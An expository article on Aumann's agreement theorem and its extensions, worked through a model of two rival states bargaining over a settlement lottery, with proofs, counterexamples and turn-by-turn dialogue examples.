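# Agreement theorems and how fast Bayesian agents converge on shared probabilities

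## Beliefs, information and common knowledge: the basic model

Agreement theorems are results in probability theory and economics about people who reason by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new information. They give conditions under which two such people must end up with the same probability for an event, even though they have learned different things. The game theorist Robert Aumann published the first in a four-page article, *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have since asked how two people could reach such an agreement, how long they would have to talk, and how much of the result holds for less than ideal reasoners.

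Suppose two rivals, A and B, both want a prize that they cannot divide, such as a throne. They can fight for it, which would harm both, or they can hold a settlement lottery, a random draw at agreed odds that gives one of them the whole prize without a fight. Both would prefer to avoid the harm of fighting. But A is fairly confident that it would win a fight and B doubts this, so odds that B considers generous may be unacceptable to A. They can still settle without agreeing exactly on A's chance of winning, and it is easy to calculate how close their estimates must be.

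### How much agreement a lottery needs

The model follows the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which treats war as a costly gamble and asks why two rational states would fight when a bargain could spare them the costs. States A and B dispute a prize that is worth 1 to the side that gets it, while going without is worth 0. A assigns probability p_A to the event that A would win a fight, and B assigns probability p_B to the same event, so B puts its own chances at 1 − p_B. The costs of fighting to A and B are c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize's value. Both sides are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average payoff.

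A expects p_A − c_A from fighting. A lottery that gives A the prize with probability q is worth q to A, so A accepts it if

q ≥ p_A − c_A.

B expects 1 − p_B − c_B from fighting and 1 − q from the lottery. B therefore accepts if 1 − q ≥ 1 − p_B − c_B, which rearranges to

q ≤ p_B + c_B.

Some value of q satisfies both conditions only if A's minimum does not exceed B's maximum:

p_A − p_B ≤ c_A + c_B.

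The two estimates may differ by as much as the combined costs of fighting, and no more.

In Fearon's example, two players bargain over $100, and either can force a fight that costs each of them $20. If both put the chances at fifty-fifty, fighting is worth $30 to each, and both prefer any deal that gives each of them more than that. In the terms used above, the costs are 0.2 each and q can be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. A deal is still possible if the players disagree considerably about the chances. If A rates its chances at 70 per cent while B gives A only 30, the gap of 0.4 equals the combined costs, and only the even lottery is acceptable to both. But if each is certain of winning, fighting is worth $80 to each, and no deal can satisfy both.

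Fearon describes the problem as mutual optimism, where the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one. In the notation here, this is p_A > p_B. Mutual optimism always narrows the band of acceptable odds, as he says, but it closes the band only when p_A − p_B is larger than the costs. He adds that rational rivals should know that there is one true probability of victory, whatever their estimates, and therefore that some deal better than fighting exists. This is correct, but it gives neither side a reason to accept any particular q, because each has to judge the offer by its own estimate.

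Risk-neutrality matters less than it might seem, since the fight and the lottery are both gambles on the same two outcomes, having the prize or not having it. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) instead models the cost of fighting as the destruction of a fraction d of the prize. The condition then becomes p_A − p_B ≤ d/(1 − d), which still limits the gap. Fearon suggests random allocation as a way round indivisible issues, and cites a report that Mafia bosses shared out construction contracts by lot to avoid wars among the families. The loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize, which Powell considers the main problem, but we assume for now that something enforces the result.

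Fearon considers three possible sources of the gap p_A − p_B. Leaders may be carried away by emotion, military analysts may read a complicated world differently, or each side may know things that the other does not about its weapons, plans or allies. He argues that, on a strict definition of rationality, only the last of these can give two rational rivals different probabilities, because rational agents with identical information should reach identical probabilities. He takes this principle from the economist John Harsanyi, and it is open to dispute. The basic model adopts it anyway, so the agents start from the same probabilities and any later difference between their probabilities comes from differences in what they have learned.

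### States, partitions and posteriors

A *state* describes everything relevant to the question, including what each agent has learned. Exactly one state is true. An *event* is a set of states, and it happens if the true state is in the set. For example, the event "A would win" is the set of all states in which A would win.

An agent's *prior* is the probability it assigns to each state before it receives any private information. If all agents have the same prior, it is a *common prior*.

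Private information then narrows down which state is the true one, usually without identifying it. An *information partition* represents this by dividing the states into cells that do not overlap. The agent learns which cell contains the true state, but nothing more. Scott Aaronson (2015) gives an example in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, a talk for high-school students. A stranger is equally likely to be an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. One agent learns the stranger's sex and the other learns the stranger's age. If the stranger is an old woman, the first agent's cell is {old woman, young woman} and the second agent's cell is {old woman, old man}.

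An agent's *posterior* for an event is the event's probability after conditioning on the agent's cell. It equals the prior probability of the states in both the event and the cell, divided by the prior probability of the cell. In Aaronson's example, the first agent's posterior for "the stranger is a woman" is 1 and the second agent's is 1/2, though neither has made a mistake.

An agent *knows* an event if its whole cell lies inside the event, meaning that the event happens in every state the agent still considers possible. This definition is demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) lists the axioms that go with partitions: what an agent knows is true, it knows whatever follows from what it knows, and it always knows whether it knows something. A general who has never imagined a certain kind of weapon violates the last axiom, because he doesn't know that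 the enemy has it and doesn't know that he lacks this knowledge.

In this model, both agents know each other's partitions. A does not know which cell B is in, but knows which cell B would be in at each state. Without this knowledge, A could hardly draw conclusions from what B says or does.

### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

An event is *mutual knowledge* if every agent knows it. The agents need not know what the others know, and sometimes this matters. Aaronson illustrates this with an old puzzle in which two children both have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not her own. Both know that at least one forehead is muddy. Neither knows that the other knows it, because her own forehead might be clean, and then the other child would see no mud. A teacher now says aloud that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether either child knows that her own forehead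 is muddy. Neither does. When the teacher asks again, both do, because each reasons that if her own forehead were clean, the other would have known the answer the first time. The teacher's announcement made this reasoning possible, even though both children already knew that at least one of them was muddy.

The announcement created *common knowledge*. An event is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The economist John Geanakoplos, in his survey *Common Knowledge* (1992), describes it as the limit of a potentially infinite chain of reasoning and works through several puzzles of this sort. The idea is older than Aumann's article. The philosopher David Lewis analysed it in a 1969 book on convention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the first mathematical treatment to a 1967 report by Morris Friedell.

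Nobody can check infinitely many levels one at a time. Partitions make it unnecessary. Call one partition coarser than another if each of its cells is a union of the other's cells. Among the partitions that are coarser than both A's and B's there is a finest one, and its name is the *meet*. To find the cell of the meet that contains the true state:

1. Start with the true state and add every other state in A's cell.
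2. For each state collected so far, add every state in B's cell for it.
3. Do the same with A's cells, then with B's again, until nothing new comes in.

An event is common knowledge at the true state exactly when it contains every state in the set the procedure produces. Aumann took this as his formal definition, which is equivalent to the endless chain. Each round of the procedure adds one more step of the form "A thinks it possible that B thinks it possible". The chain holds at every level unless the procedure reaches a state outside the event. In that case, at some level, an agent cannot rule out that another agent doubts the event.

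In Aaronson's example of the stranger, we can start the procedure from "old woman". The first agent's cell adds the young woman, and the second agent's cells then add the old man and the young man. The meet therefore has a single cell containing all four, so nothing about the stranger's age or sex is common knowledge. If the first agent's partition had separated the ages as well as the sexes, the meet would have had two cells, old and young, and the stranger's age would have been common knowledge.

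### Nine states and a refused lottery

The rivals can now go into the model. There are nine states, numbered 1 to 9, and under the common prior each has probability 1/9. A would win the fight in states 3 and 4, and B would win in all the others. (A real battle also involves luck, but one can write the luck into the description of the state.) The information partitions are:

- A: {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8}, {9}
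- B: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9}

The table gives each side's posterior for "A would win" in every state.

| State | Who would win | A's posterior | B's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | B | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | A | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | A | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 5, 6 | B | 0 | 1/3 |
| 7, 8 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | B | 0 | 0 |

Let the true state be 1. A knows only that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4. A would win in two of these four states, so it says its probability of winning is 1/2. B knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and A would win in one of these three, so B says the probability is 1/3. The prior probability was 2/9, so both sides have learned something that favours A, although A would lose in state 1 and neither side knows that it would lose.

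Suppose that fighting would cost each side 0.05. A then accepts only lotteries that give it at least a 1/2 − 0.05 = 0.45 chance of winning, while B accepts only those that give A at most 1/3 + 0.05, or about 0.383. No lottery is acceptable to both, because their estimates differ by 1/6, about 0.167, and the combined costs are only 0.10. With these same estimates, a mutually acceptable lottery would exist if the combined costs were at least 1/6.

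Each rival already knows the other's estimate, so their disagreement is mutual knowledge. Ignorance of the estimates therefore does not explain why they are stuck. B's posterior is 1/3 in all four states that A considers possible, so A knows B's estimate before B announces it. The three states that B considers possible all lie in A's first cell, where A's posterior is 1/2, so B also knows A's estimate.

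The event "A's posterior is 1/2 and B's is 1/3" is the set {1, 2, 3, 4}. A knows that this event has occurred but cannot rule out state 4, where B's cell would be {4, 5, 6}. B would then think the state could be 5 or 6, where A's posterior is 0. So A does not know that B knows A's estimate. B does know that A knows both numbers, but the numbers are not common knowledge, because that requires both agents to have such knowledge at every level, and A lacks it at the second.

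The meet confirms this. Starting from state 1, A's cell adds 2, 3 and 4. From 4, B's cell adds 5 and 6. From 5, A's cell adds 7 and 8, and from 7, B's cell adds 9. All nine states are therefore in one cell of the meet, so the only event that is common knowledge at the start is the one containing every state. The rivals have common knowledge of the rules (the prior, the two partitions and the states in which A would win) but of nothing about the actual state. Both know that state 9 is not the actual state, but even this is not common knowledge.

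By Aumann's theorem, two people with the same prior can hold different posteriors for an event only if those posteriors are not common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two such people, if their information partitions are finite, can reach a shared posterior by taking turns announcing their estimates.

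## Aumann's theorem and its premises

Aumann proved that if A and B have a common prior P, and at the true state it is common knowledge that A's posterior for an event E is q_A and B's is q_B, then q_A = q_B. He published the result "with some diffidence" because he thought it was so simple given the right framework.

### The proof

Let M be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Anything that is common knowledge holds at every state in M.

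1. M is a union of A's cells. Call them C_1, …, C_k. They do not overlap.
2. A's posterior is q_A at every state in M, so P(E ∩ C_j) = q_A · P(C_j) for each of these cells.
3. Adding the equations gives P(E ∩ M) = q_A · P(M), so q_A = P(E | M).
4. M is also a union of B's cells, and the same steps give q_B = P(E | M).

The cells must all have positive prior probability, since otherwise the posteriors would not exist.

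In the nine-state example, M contains every state. A's posterior is 1/2 in four states and 0 in the other five, which averages to 2/9. B's posterior is 1/3 in six states and 0 in the other three, which also averages to 2/9. The two averages over M always match because both equal P(E | M). When the posteriors are common knowledge, neither varies within M, so both equal this shared average.

Both posteriors have to be common knowledge. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, where the first person's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the second person's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}, and the event is {1, 4}. The first person's posterior is 1/2 in every state, so it is common knowledge. The second person's is 1/3 in the first three states and 1 in the fourth. At state 1, each person knows the other's posterior, but the two posteriors differ.

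The theorem applies to people whose posteriors are already common knowledge and does not describe how they become so. Exchanging posteriors can change them. In another of Aumann's examples, two people have the same uniform prior over a coin's bias, and each privately tosses the coin once. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. The original numbers were never common knowledge as current estimates, because both people revised them on hearing each other's.

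### Knowing which prior is the common one

The proof uses the same P in every cell of M, including cells that neither agent is actually in. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2014), the philosopher Harvey Lederman argues that this requires four assumptions that the usual statement of the theorem doesn't mention. It must be common knowledge between the agents which prior they share, that they both update by conditioning, that they both know what they know, and that they both condition only on truths.

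In nearly all his counterexamples, the agents share a prior, condition correctly and believe only truths at the actual state. They lack only common knowledge of these facts, yet they end up with common knowledge of unequal posteriors.

His first example has six states and two agents, Evens and Odds. Evens has the cells {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, and always has a uniform prior. Odds has the cells {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Odds also has the uniform prior in states 1 to 3, but in states 4 to 6 would have a prior that gives 4/9 to state 5 and 1/9 to each of the others. The event is {2, 4, 6}. Evens gives it 1/2 in every state. Odds gives it 1/3 in every state, because in the second cell the event has prior probability 2/9 out of the cell's total of 6/9. Since neither posterior varies across states, both are common knowledge.

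In state 1, the two agents have the same prior and Odds knows this. But Odds cannot rule out state 3, where Evens would think that the state might be 4 and that Odds might have the other prior. Step 3 of Aumann's proof fails here because Odds would use different priors in different cells, so the equations no longer add up to P(E | M).

In Lederman's second example, the agents have common knowledge that they share a prior, but not of which prior it is, and they still hold posteriors of 2/3 and 1/2. This addresses the objection that rational agents should at least know that they share a prior. Lederman also shows that they can know which prior it is to any finite number of levels and still disagree.

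As Lederman says, the principle that identical information should lead to identical probabilities supports the claim that rational people have the same prior, but not that they know which prior it is. The right prior might depend on undiscovered physical laws or on mathematics that nobody has worked out. The point seems fair for our rivals. Two general staffs trained at the same academy could be confident that they reason alike about war without knowing what odds they would both have given before any intelligence came in.

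### Updating by conditioning, and on truths

Lederman's example about conditioning has six equally likely states. Arnheim has the cells {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, while Diotima has {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Arnheim gives the event {1, 6} probability 1/3 in either cell. Diotima conditions correctly in her first cell and gives it 1/2. In her second cell, she would put too much weight on state 6 and again give the event 1/2, when the correct answer is 1/4. If the true state is 1, neither makes a mistake, and it is common knowledge that their posteriors are 1/3 and 1/2.

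Aumann made a similar point in 1976 when he noted that people who respect each other's judgement may still suspect each other of systematic errors in calculating posteriors. Lederman concedes that this example shows less than the ones about priors. If rationality includes conditioning, common knowledge that both agents are rational rules the example out.

The assumption about truth is harder to defend. To adapt one of Lederman's examples to the rivals, suppose that a third country is equally likely to join A or stay at home, and that it promises A its support in either case. A believes the promise and becomes certain of support. B knows that A is certain, learns nothing else, and stays at 1/2. If the third country does intend to join A, nobody believes anything false, yet A's posterior of 1 and B's of 1/2 are common belief (the counterpart of common knowledge for beliefs that may be false).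 This disagreement requires only that B think A might be mistaken.

The obvious reply is that A conditioned on the wrong event. A learned only that the third country made a promise. The promise would have come in either case, so it rules nothing out, and A should have stayed at 1/2 as well. In 1999, Giacomo Bonanno and Klaus Nehring built this idea into the definition of a common prior by having each agent condition on the event that it has the beliefs it has. They then proved an agreement theorem without assuming that beliefs are true.

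Lederman objects that the definition in *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* requires the common prior to give probability zero to any state where someone believes something false, which reintroduces the assumption of truth. He also thinks agents should condition on their information, not on the fact that they have it.

John Collins defends the theorem in another way, arguing that no rational agent would give positive prior probability to a state where it would be certain of a falsehood. Lederman answers that this principle is reasonable only for agents who are sure that their evidence will be true.

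The first reply seems right for ideal reasoners, since they can always update on the fact that a report was made rather than on what it says. But actual governments often take a trusted source at its word and know that their rivals do the same, so Lederman's case is realistic for them.

### Knowing what one knows

In Lederman's example of imperfect self-knowledge, an experimenter shows Clarisse one of six equally likely rectangles from a distance. The rectangles measure 10 × 10, 10 × 11, 10.5 × 10.5, 11 × 10.5, 11.5 × 10 and 11.5 × 11 cm. She cannot detect differences of less than 0.6 cm in either dimension. The event is that the rectangle's first dimension is 10 or 11.5 cm, which is true of four of the six.

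If she sees the 10 × 10 rectangle, she thinks it might instead be the 10.5 × 10.5 one, and gives the event probability 1/2. If she sees the 10.5 × 10.5 rectangle, four rectangles are possible as far as she can tell, and two of them belong to the event, so she also gives it 1/2. The other cases work the same way. Walter knows all of this but sees nothing, so his posterior is 4/6 = 2/3. It is common knowledge that her posterior is 1/2 and his is 2/3.

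Clarisse does not always know what she knows. When she sees the 10 × 10 rectangle, she knows that it is not the 11 × 10.5 one. But she cannot rule out the 10.5 × 10.5 rectangle, and if she were looking at that one, she could not rule out the 11 × 10.5 one. Her sets of possibilities therefore overlap, and adding them up as in Aumann's proof counts the two middle rectangles more often than the others. Lederman also gives a version in which Clarisse does know what she knows at the actual state, but Walter cannot be sure that she does. They still disagree, with probabilities of 1/2 and 5/8.

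Aumann's theorem assumes that each agent's information forms a partition, so an agent always knows whether it knows something. Michael Bacharach (1985) and Dov Samet (1990) proved that, with finitely many states, the theorem also holds without partitions if agents' information is true and they know what they know. It therefore covers a general who has never imagined a certain kind of weapon, and so doesn't know that he doesn't know about it.

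Such an agent's possible sets of information may also overlap, but every overlap is made up of smaller sets that the agent could have as its information. If S and T are two sets where the agent's posterior is q, and it is also q on their overlap, then

P(E ∩ (S ∪ T)) = q·P(S) + q·P(T) − q·P(S ∩ T) = q·P(S ∪ T).

Subtracting the overlap corrects the double counting, but this does not work for Clarisse, because she could never know that the rectangle is exactly 10.5 × 10.5. Samet showed in 1992 that the theorem can also fail for agents of the kind he and Bacharach considered if there are infinitely many states.

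Geanakoplos tried to weaken the condition further in 1989. An event is self-evident to an agent if the agent knows it whenever it happens. His condition, *balancedness*, is that for each self-evident event, one can assign positive or negative weights to the agent's possible information sets so that the weights of the sets containing any given state sum to one if the state is in the event and zero if it is not. He claimed that agents who meet this condition and have true information cannot agree to disagree.

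Lederman found a counterexample with five equally likely states. The first agent considers {1, 2} possible in states 1 and 2, {2, 3} in state 3, {4, 5} in state 4, and all five states in state 5. The second agent has the cells {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. For the event {1, 3}, the first agent's posterior is 1/2 throughout states 1 to 3 and the second agent's is 2/3, and both posteriors are common knowledge there. The first agent is balanced only because {1, 2, 3} is the set of all five states minus {4, 5}, and it has those two sets as its information only in states 5 and 4, respectively.

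Lederman's repair, *local balancedness*, allows only sets of information that the agent could have inside the self-evident event. With this change he proves the theorem again, in a version that also covers infinitely many states and does not require the agents' beliefs to be true.

### Almost common knowledge

Common knowledge looks like the hardest premise to satisfy. Two people may have it if they witness an event together and see each other doing so, but exchanging messages over an unreliable channel never produces it, as Ariel Rubinstein's email game (1989) illustrates.

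The game has two players, each with a safe action and a risky one. The safe action has a payoff of zero. The situation is usually ordinary and occasionally special. In the special situation, both players gain if both take the risky action, but a player who takes it alone loses more than they would have gained by taking it together. Only the first player observes the situation. If it is special, her computer sends the second player's computer a message, his computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of being lost, and each player sees only how many messages his or her own computer has sent.

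Suppose the first player takes the safe action in the ordinary situation. If no message arrives, the second player thinks the situation is probably ordinary, so he plays safe too. Now suppose the first player's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message was lost, which has probability ε, or the reply was, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. Given that one of them was lost, the probability that it was the message is 1/(2 − ε), slightly more than half. If it was the message, the second player is playing safe, so the risky action has the lower expected payoff and the first player plays safe. The same reasoning applies to the second player after one reply, and so on for any number of messages, so in equilibrium they never take the risky action.

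Posteriors can behave in the same way, as the rivals example shows with these eight states. Each state's prior probability is its weight divided by 192.

| State | Weight | Who would win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 1 | B |
| 3 | 3 | B |
| 4 | 6 | A |
| 5 | 12 | B |
| 6 | 24 | A |
| 7 | 48 | B |
| 8 | 96 | A |

A's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}, and in each of them A gives itself a 2/3 probability of winning. B's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7} and {8}, and B gives A a 1/3 probability of winning in the first three and 1 in the last. If the true state is 1, both rivals know the two posteriors, both know that both know them, and so on for five levels. Their posteriors still differ by 1/3, and no lottery is acceptable to both unless their combined losses from fighting would be at least 1/3 of the prize. Adding another state with twice the weight of the last one adds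 another level, so the disagreement can persist through any finite number of levels.

A better approximation of common knowledge keeps every level but weakens each one slightly. Monderer and Samet did this in 1989 with common p-belief. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) defines an event X as common p-belief at a state if some event Z contains that state and, at every state in Z, each agent gives Z and X each a probability of at least p.

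Monderer and Samet proved that if the posteriors of agents with a common prior are common p-belief, they differ by at most 2(1 − p). Zvika Neeman later halved the bound to 1 − p, and it has a short proof. Let C be the event that the posteriors r_A and r_B are common p-belief, and let D_A be the set of states where A gives C a probability of at least p. D_A contains C and is a union of A's cells, and A's posterior is r_A throughout. Averaging over those cells, as Aumann did, gives r_A = P(E | D_A). Now let s_A = P(C | D_A), which is at least p, and let x = P(E | C). The part of D_A outside C has a share of 1 − s_A, and at most all of it lies in E, so

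r_A ≤ s_A·x + (1 − s_A).

For B, define D_B and s_B in the same way. At worst, no part of D_B outside C lies in E, so r_B ≥ s_B·x. Subtracting gives

r_A − r_B ≤ 1 − s_A(1 − x) − s_B·x ≤ 1 − p.

Swapping A and B gives the same bound in the other direction. With p = 0.95, the two posteriors differ by at most 0.05, whereas the original bound allowed 0.10. In some examples the difference is exactly 1 − p, so no smaller bound holds in general.

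A mutually acceptable lottery therefore exists for the rivals whenever their posteriors are common p-belief with p at least 1 − (c_A + c_B). If fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.05, p = 0.9 is enough.

The bound also explains the two failures above. In the email game, a player waiting for a reply always thinks the last message was more likely than not lost, so the special situation never becomes common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more. In the eight-state example, the posteriors are common p-belief in state 1 only for p up to 1/2, and at p = 1/2 the bound allows a gap of up to 1/2.

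Common p-belief also weakens part of Lederman's critique. Suppose the agents have partitions, and they have common p-belief of their posteriors and of the fact that both condition on the same particular prior. The proof still works, because it uses only cells that overlap with C, and in those cells both agents do condition on that prior. Small doubts about the other agent's prior or arithmetic therefore allow only a small disagreement, provided the doubts stay small at every level. They do not stay small in the Evens and Odds example, because in state 3 Evens assigns probability 1/2 to Odds having the other prior.

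### From probabilities to decisions

Jonathan Cave (1983) and Bacharach replaced posteriors with decisions. Suppose both agents follow the same rule, which assigns a decision to every possible body of information. The rule must satisfy a version of Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which here means that if it gives the same decision for S and for T, and S and T cannot both be true, it also gives that decision for "S or T". If the agents' decisions are common knowledge, the decisions must be the same. The proof follows Aumann's. The rule gives A's decision in each of A's cells in M, so it gives that decision for M, and by the same argument it gives B's decision for M.

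Conditional probabilities satisfy the principle, so Aumann's theorem is a special case. The result applies to two advisers on the same side who would choose alike if they had the same information, but not to A and B, who want opposite outcomes.

Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected in 1990 that the proof applies the rule to information the agent could never have. Suppose A always learns either S or T. To know only "S or T", A would have to know neither S nor T. But an agent with a partition would know that it didn't know S, and could infer T because it always learns one or the other. A can therefore never know only "S or T", and it is unclear what it means to say how A would decide in that state.

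Lederman replies that the rule need not describe A in particular. It can specify what anyone with a given body of evidence should conclude, and someone else could have exactly the evidence "S or T". Samet avoids the problem by changing the principle so that it refers only to possible states of knowledge. In his version, which Pacuit and Yang quote, an agent who knows that another is at least as well informed, and knows the other's decision, makes the same decision.

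Lederman also has a doubt about the principle itself. Suppose a bookmaker charges a small fee and offers odds on an election that match a businessman's own probabilities. The businessman would bet if he knew that the Republican would win, or if he knew that the Democrat would, but he should not bet without knowing who will win. The example depends on treating "place a bet" as a single decision. If betting on the Republican and betting on the Democrat are different decisions, the principle does not apply. Lederman says it is controversial whether the example affects the formal version.

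### Agreement without a common prior or partitions

Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, derive the theorem from weaker assumptions. Each agent has a family of events that it might receive as information, and a separate probability distribution for each event instead of a single prior. These distributions follow two rules. First, an agent that receives G as information gives G probability 1. Second, if F lies inside G, the probability of any part of F given G equals the probability of F given G times the probability of that part given F.

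These rules specify what agents would believe after learning something they had considered impossible, which an ordinary prior leaves open, but they do not guarantee agreement. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob are both initially certain that the state is d. If Alice learns that it is b or c, she becomes certain of b, and if Bob learns that it is a, b or c, he becomes certain of c. At state b or c, they have common certainty that Alice gives b probability 1 and Bob gives it 0.

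Yang and Brandenburger add three conditions to exclude such cases:

- *Certainty reflection*: an agent that gives an event probability q is certain that it does so.
- *1-closedness*: if an agent would be certain of some part of its information, then that part is also in the family of events that it might receive as information.
- *Local consistency*: given the smallest event around the true state that belongs to both agents' families, both have the same probabilities.

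Alice and Bob violate the second condition because Alice is certain of b although her only information is "b or c". Adding the missing events to their families removes the common certainty of disagreement. It also shows that Alice and Bob have different beliefs given "b or c", so local consistency has to hold after the missing events are added.

Local consistency replaces the common prior. In another of Yang and Brandenburger's examples, Alice initially puts all her probability on a and b, while Bob puts all of his on c and d. Alice and Bob would still have the same probabilities if they learned that the state was a or b, and this is enough. The agents still need to share beliefs, but only about the event that matters at the true state. Aumann's proof likewise uses the prior only within M. Yang and Brandenburger do not know whether the theorem needs certainty reflection, and their proof assumes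 finitely many states.

Physicists have asked whether the theorem holds in quantum theory. *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology* (Cepollaro and Di Biagio, 2026) shows that it holds whenever a theory gives joint probabilities for the outcomes of the measurements involved.

### When the same estimate can be common knowledge

Aumann's theorem rules out common knowledge of different posteriors, but it does not guarantee that common knowledge of equal posteriors is possible. *Agreeing to agree* (Lehrer and Samet, 2011) considers two firms that each know only whether they themselves are profitable. With a suitable prior, it can be common knowledge that both firms give the same probability to "we are in the same situation". For the event "the first firm is losing money and the second is profitable", the only shared probability that can be common knowledge is 0. The first firm gives this event probability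 0 when it is profitable, and since only the set of all states is common knowledge, a commonly known posterior would have to be 0 in every state.

With finitely many states, some common prior allows the agents to have common knowledge of a shared posterior strictly between 0 and 1 if and only if, at some state, it is common knowledge that neither knows whether the event happened. With infinitely many states, there must also be a finite set of states where this mutual ignorance is common knowledge and remains so after the agents learn that the true state is in the set.

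One of their examples applies directly to the rivals. Suppose each side's strength is a whole number known only to that side, and A wins if it is stronger, while B wins otherwise. Suppose also that public announcements have left a finite set of possibilities in which neither side can tell who would win. Take the greatest strength A might have in this set. At that strength A must still think it could lose, so B might be at least as strong. But then B would know that A could not win, which contradicts the assumption. Lehrer and Samet prove that a shared posterior between 0 and 1 cannot be common knowledge here even if the strengths have no upper limit.

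If these rivals talk until their posteriors are common knowledge, they must therefore end up certain of who would win. A lottery acceptable to both would still exist, but it would give the weaker side a chance of winning no greater than the stronger side's cost of fighting. The rivals can end with common knowledge of less extreme odds only if luck affects the fight or they are unsure of their own strength.

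## How announcing probabilities in turn leads to agreement

In 1982, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis described a dialogue that produces the common knowledge Aumann's theorem requires. In this *standard protocol*, two agents take turns announcing their current posterior for an event, and each updates on the other's announcement. They exchange only these posteriors, not their evidence.

When A announces a posterior, B uses its knowledge of A's partition to rule out the states in which A would have announced something else. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) writes this as an operation on B's whole partition, which splits every cell according to what A would have announced in each state. The cells that B is not in matter too, because A needs to know what B would have learned in them to interpret B's reply.

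The protocol also assumes honest announcements. Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2022), in *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors*, justify this by supposing that the agents do not compete and that each faces a decision that depends only on whether the event happens. Our rivals do compete, and A would get better odds in a lottery if B overestimated A's strength. For now, we assume that they are truthful anyway.

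### Why the dialogue ends

Suppose both information partitions are finite. The *public set* is the set of states consistent with every announcement so far. It starts as M, the cell of the meet that contains the true state, and each announcement removes the states in which the speaker would have announced a different probability. An announcement is informative if it removes at least one state.

1. A speaker's posterior is the same throughout its cell, so an informative announcement removes everything that was left of at least one of the speaker's cells.
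2. Each agent has finitely many cells, and no announcement removes the true state. The informative announcements must therefore run out.
3. Suppose A has just spoken and B's reply is uninformative. B's posterior is then the same in every state of the public set. So is A's, because A's announcement removed every state where it differed and B's reply has given A nothing new.
4. Both posteriors are now common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem, and neither changes again.

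This argument also limits the length of the dialogue. Polemarchakis (2016) points out in *Rational Dialogs* that if each agent makes one announcement per round, the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of cells in the first speaker's partition. The same reasoning applies to the second speaker, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of cells in the smaller partition.

If each rival knows the answers to 20 independent yes-or-no questions about its own forces, each partition has 2^20 cells and the bound allows more than a million rounds. Agents who only want to agree approximately can do so with far fewer messages.

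### The rivals' dialogue

The states and partitions in the nine-state example follow those of an example in Geanakoplos's 1992 survey. The true state is 1, where A's posterior for "A would win" is 1/2 and B's is 1/3. B speaks first.

| Speaker | Announcement | States removed | What the speaker would have announced there |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| A | 1/2 | 5, 6 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 4 | 1 |
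| A | 1/3 | none | – |

Neither rival learns anything about the actual state from the first two announcements, because each already knew the other's posterior. But the announcements make it common knowledge that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so A can learn from B's next announcement. If the state were 4, B would have started with the cell {4, 5, 6}, A's announcement would have ruled out 5 and 6, and B would now be certain that A would win. B instead repeats 1/3, so A learns that the state is not 4 and lowers its estimate to 1/3.

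B therefore announces the same number twice, but the first announcement rules out states 7 to 9 and the second rules out state 4. Had the state been 4, the first two announcements of the exchange would have been the same, and B's next would have been 1 instead of 1/3.

The rivals can now settle. If fighting loses each side 0.05 of the prize's value, A accepts any lottery that gives it at least a 0.283 chance of the prize, and B accepts any that gives A at most a 0.383 chance. Before they talked, A wanted at least 0.45, and no lottery was acceptable to both. A accepts less because it now believes that its chance of winning a fight is only 1/3, so it has not made a concession in the usual sense.

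If A speaks first, the dialogue is one announcement shorter (1/2, 1/3, 1/3) and ends at the same number. In other cases the order affects the result. Polemarchakis gives an example where the agents settle on 1 if one of them speaks first, but on 1/2 if the other does, because the second order leaves some of their information unused.

### Repeating the same numbers until the last step

For any n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed how to construct a dialogue in which the agents repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and then agree. The eight-state example used earlier to illustrate almost common knowledge follows this pattern. In state 1, A's posterior is 2/3 and B's is 1/3.

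A first announces 2/3, which rules out nothing because A would announce 2/3 in every state. B announces 1/3, which rules out state 8, where B would have announced 1. A then repeats 2/3, which rules out state 7, because with state 8 gone A would have known there that B would win and announced 0. B repeats 1/3, which rules out state 6. Each further announcement rules out the next state down, until A's fourth announcement of 2/3 rules out state 3. Only states 1 and 2 are left, and B moves from 1/3 to 2/3.

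The whole dialogue is:

2/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1/3, 2/3, 2/3.

Each partition has four cells and the dialogue takes four rounds, the most the bound allows. Adding two states in the same pattern adds another round.

Neither rival's announced probability changes during the first seven announcements, so a listener might conclude that the talks had failed. With costs of 0.05 each, no lottery is acceptable to both rivals until B's last announcement. After it, they can accept any lottery that gives A a chance between about 0.62 and 0.72. A rival that broke off talks because the other side hadn't changed its probability could therefore do so one announcement too early.

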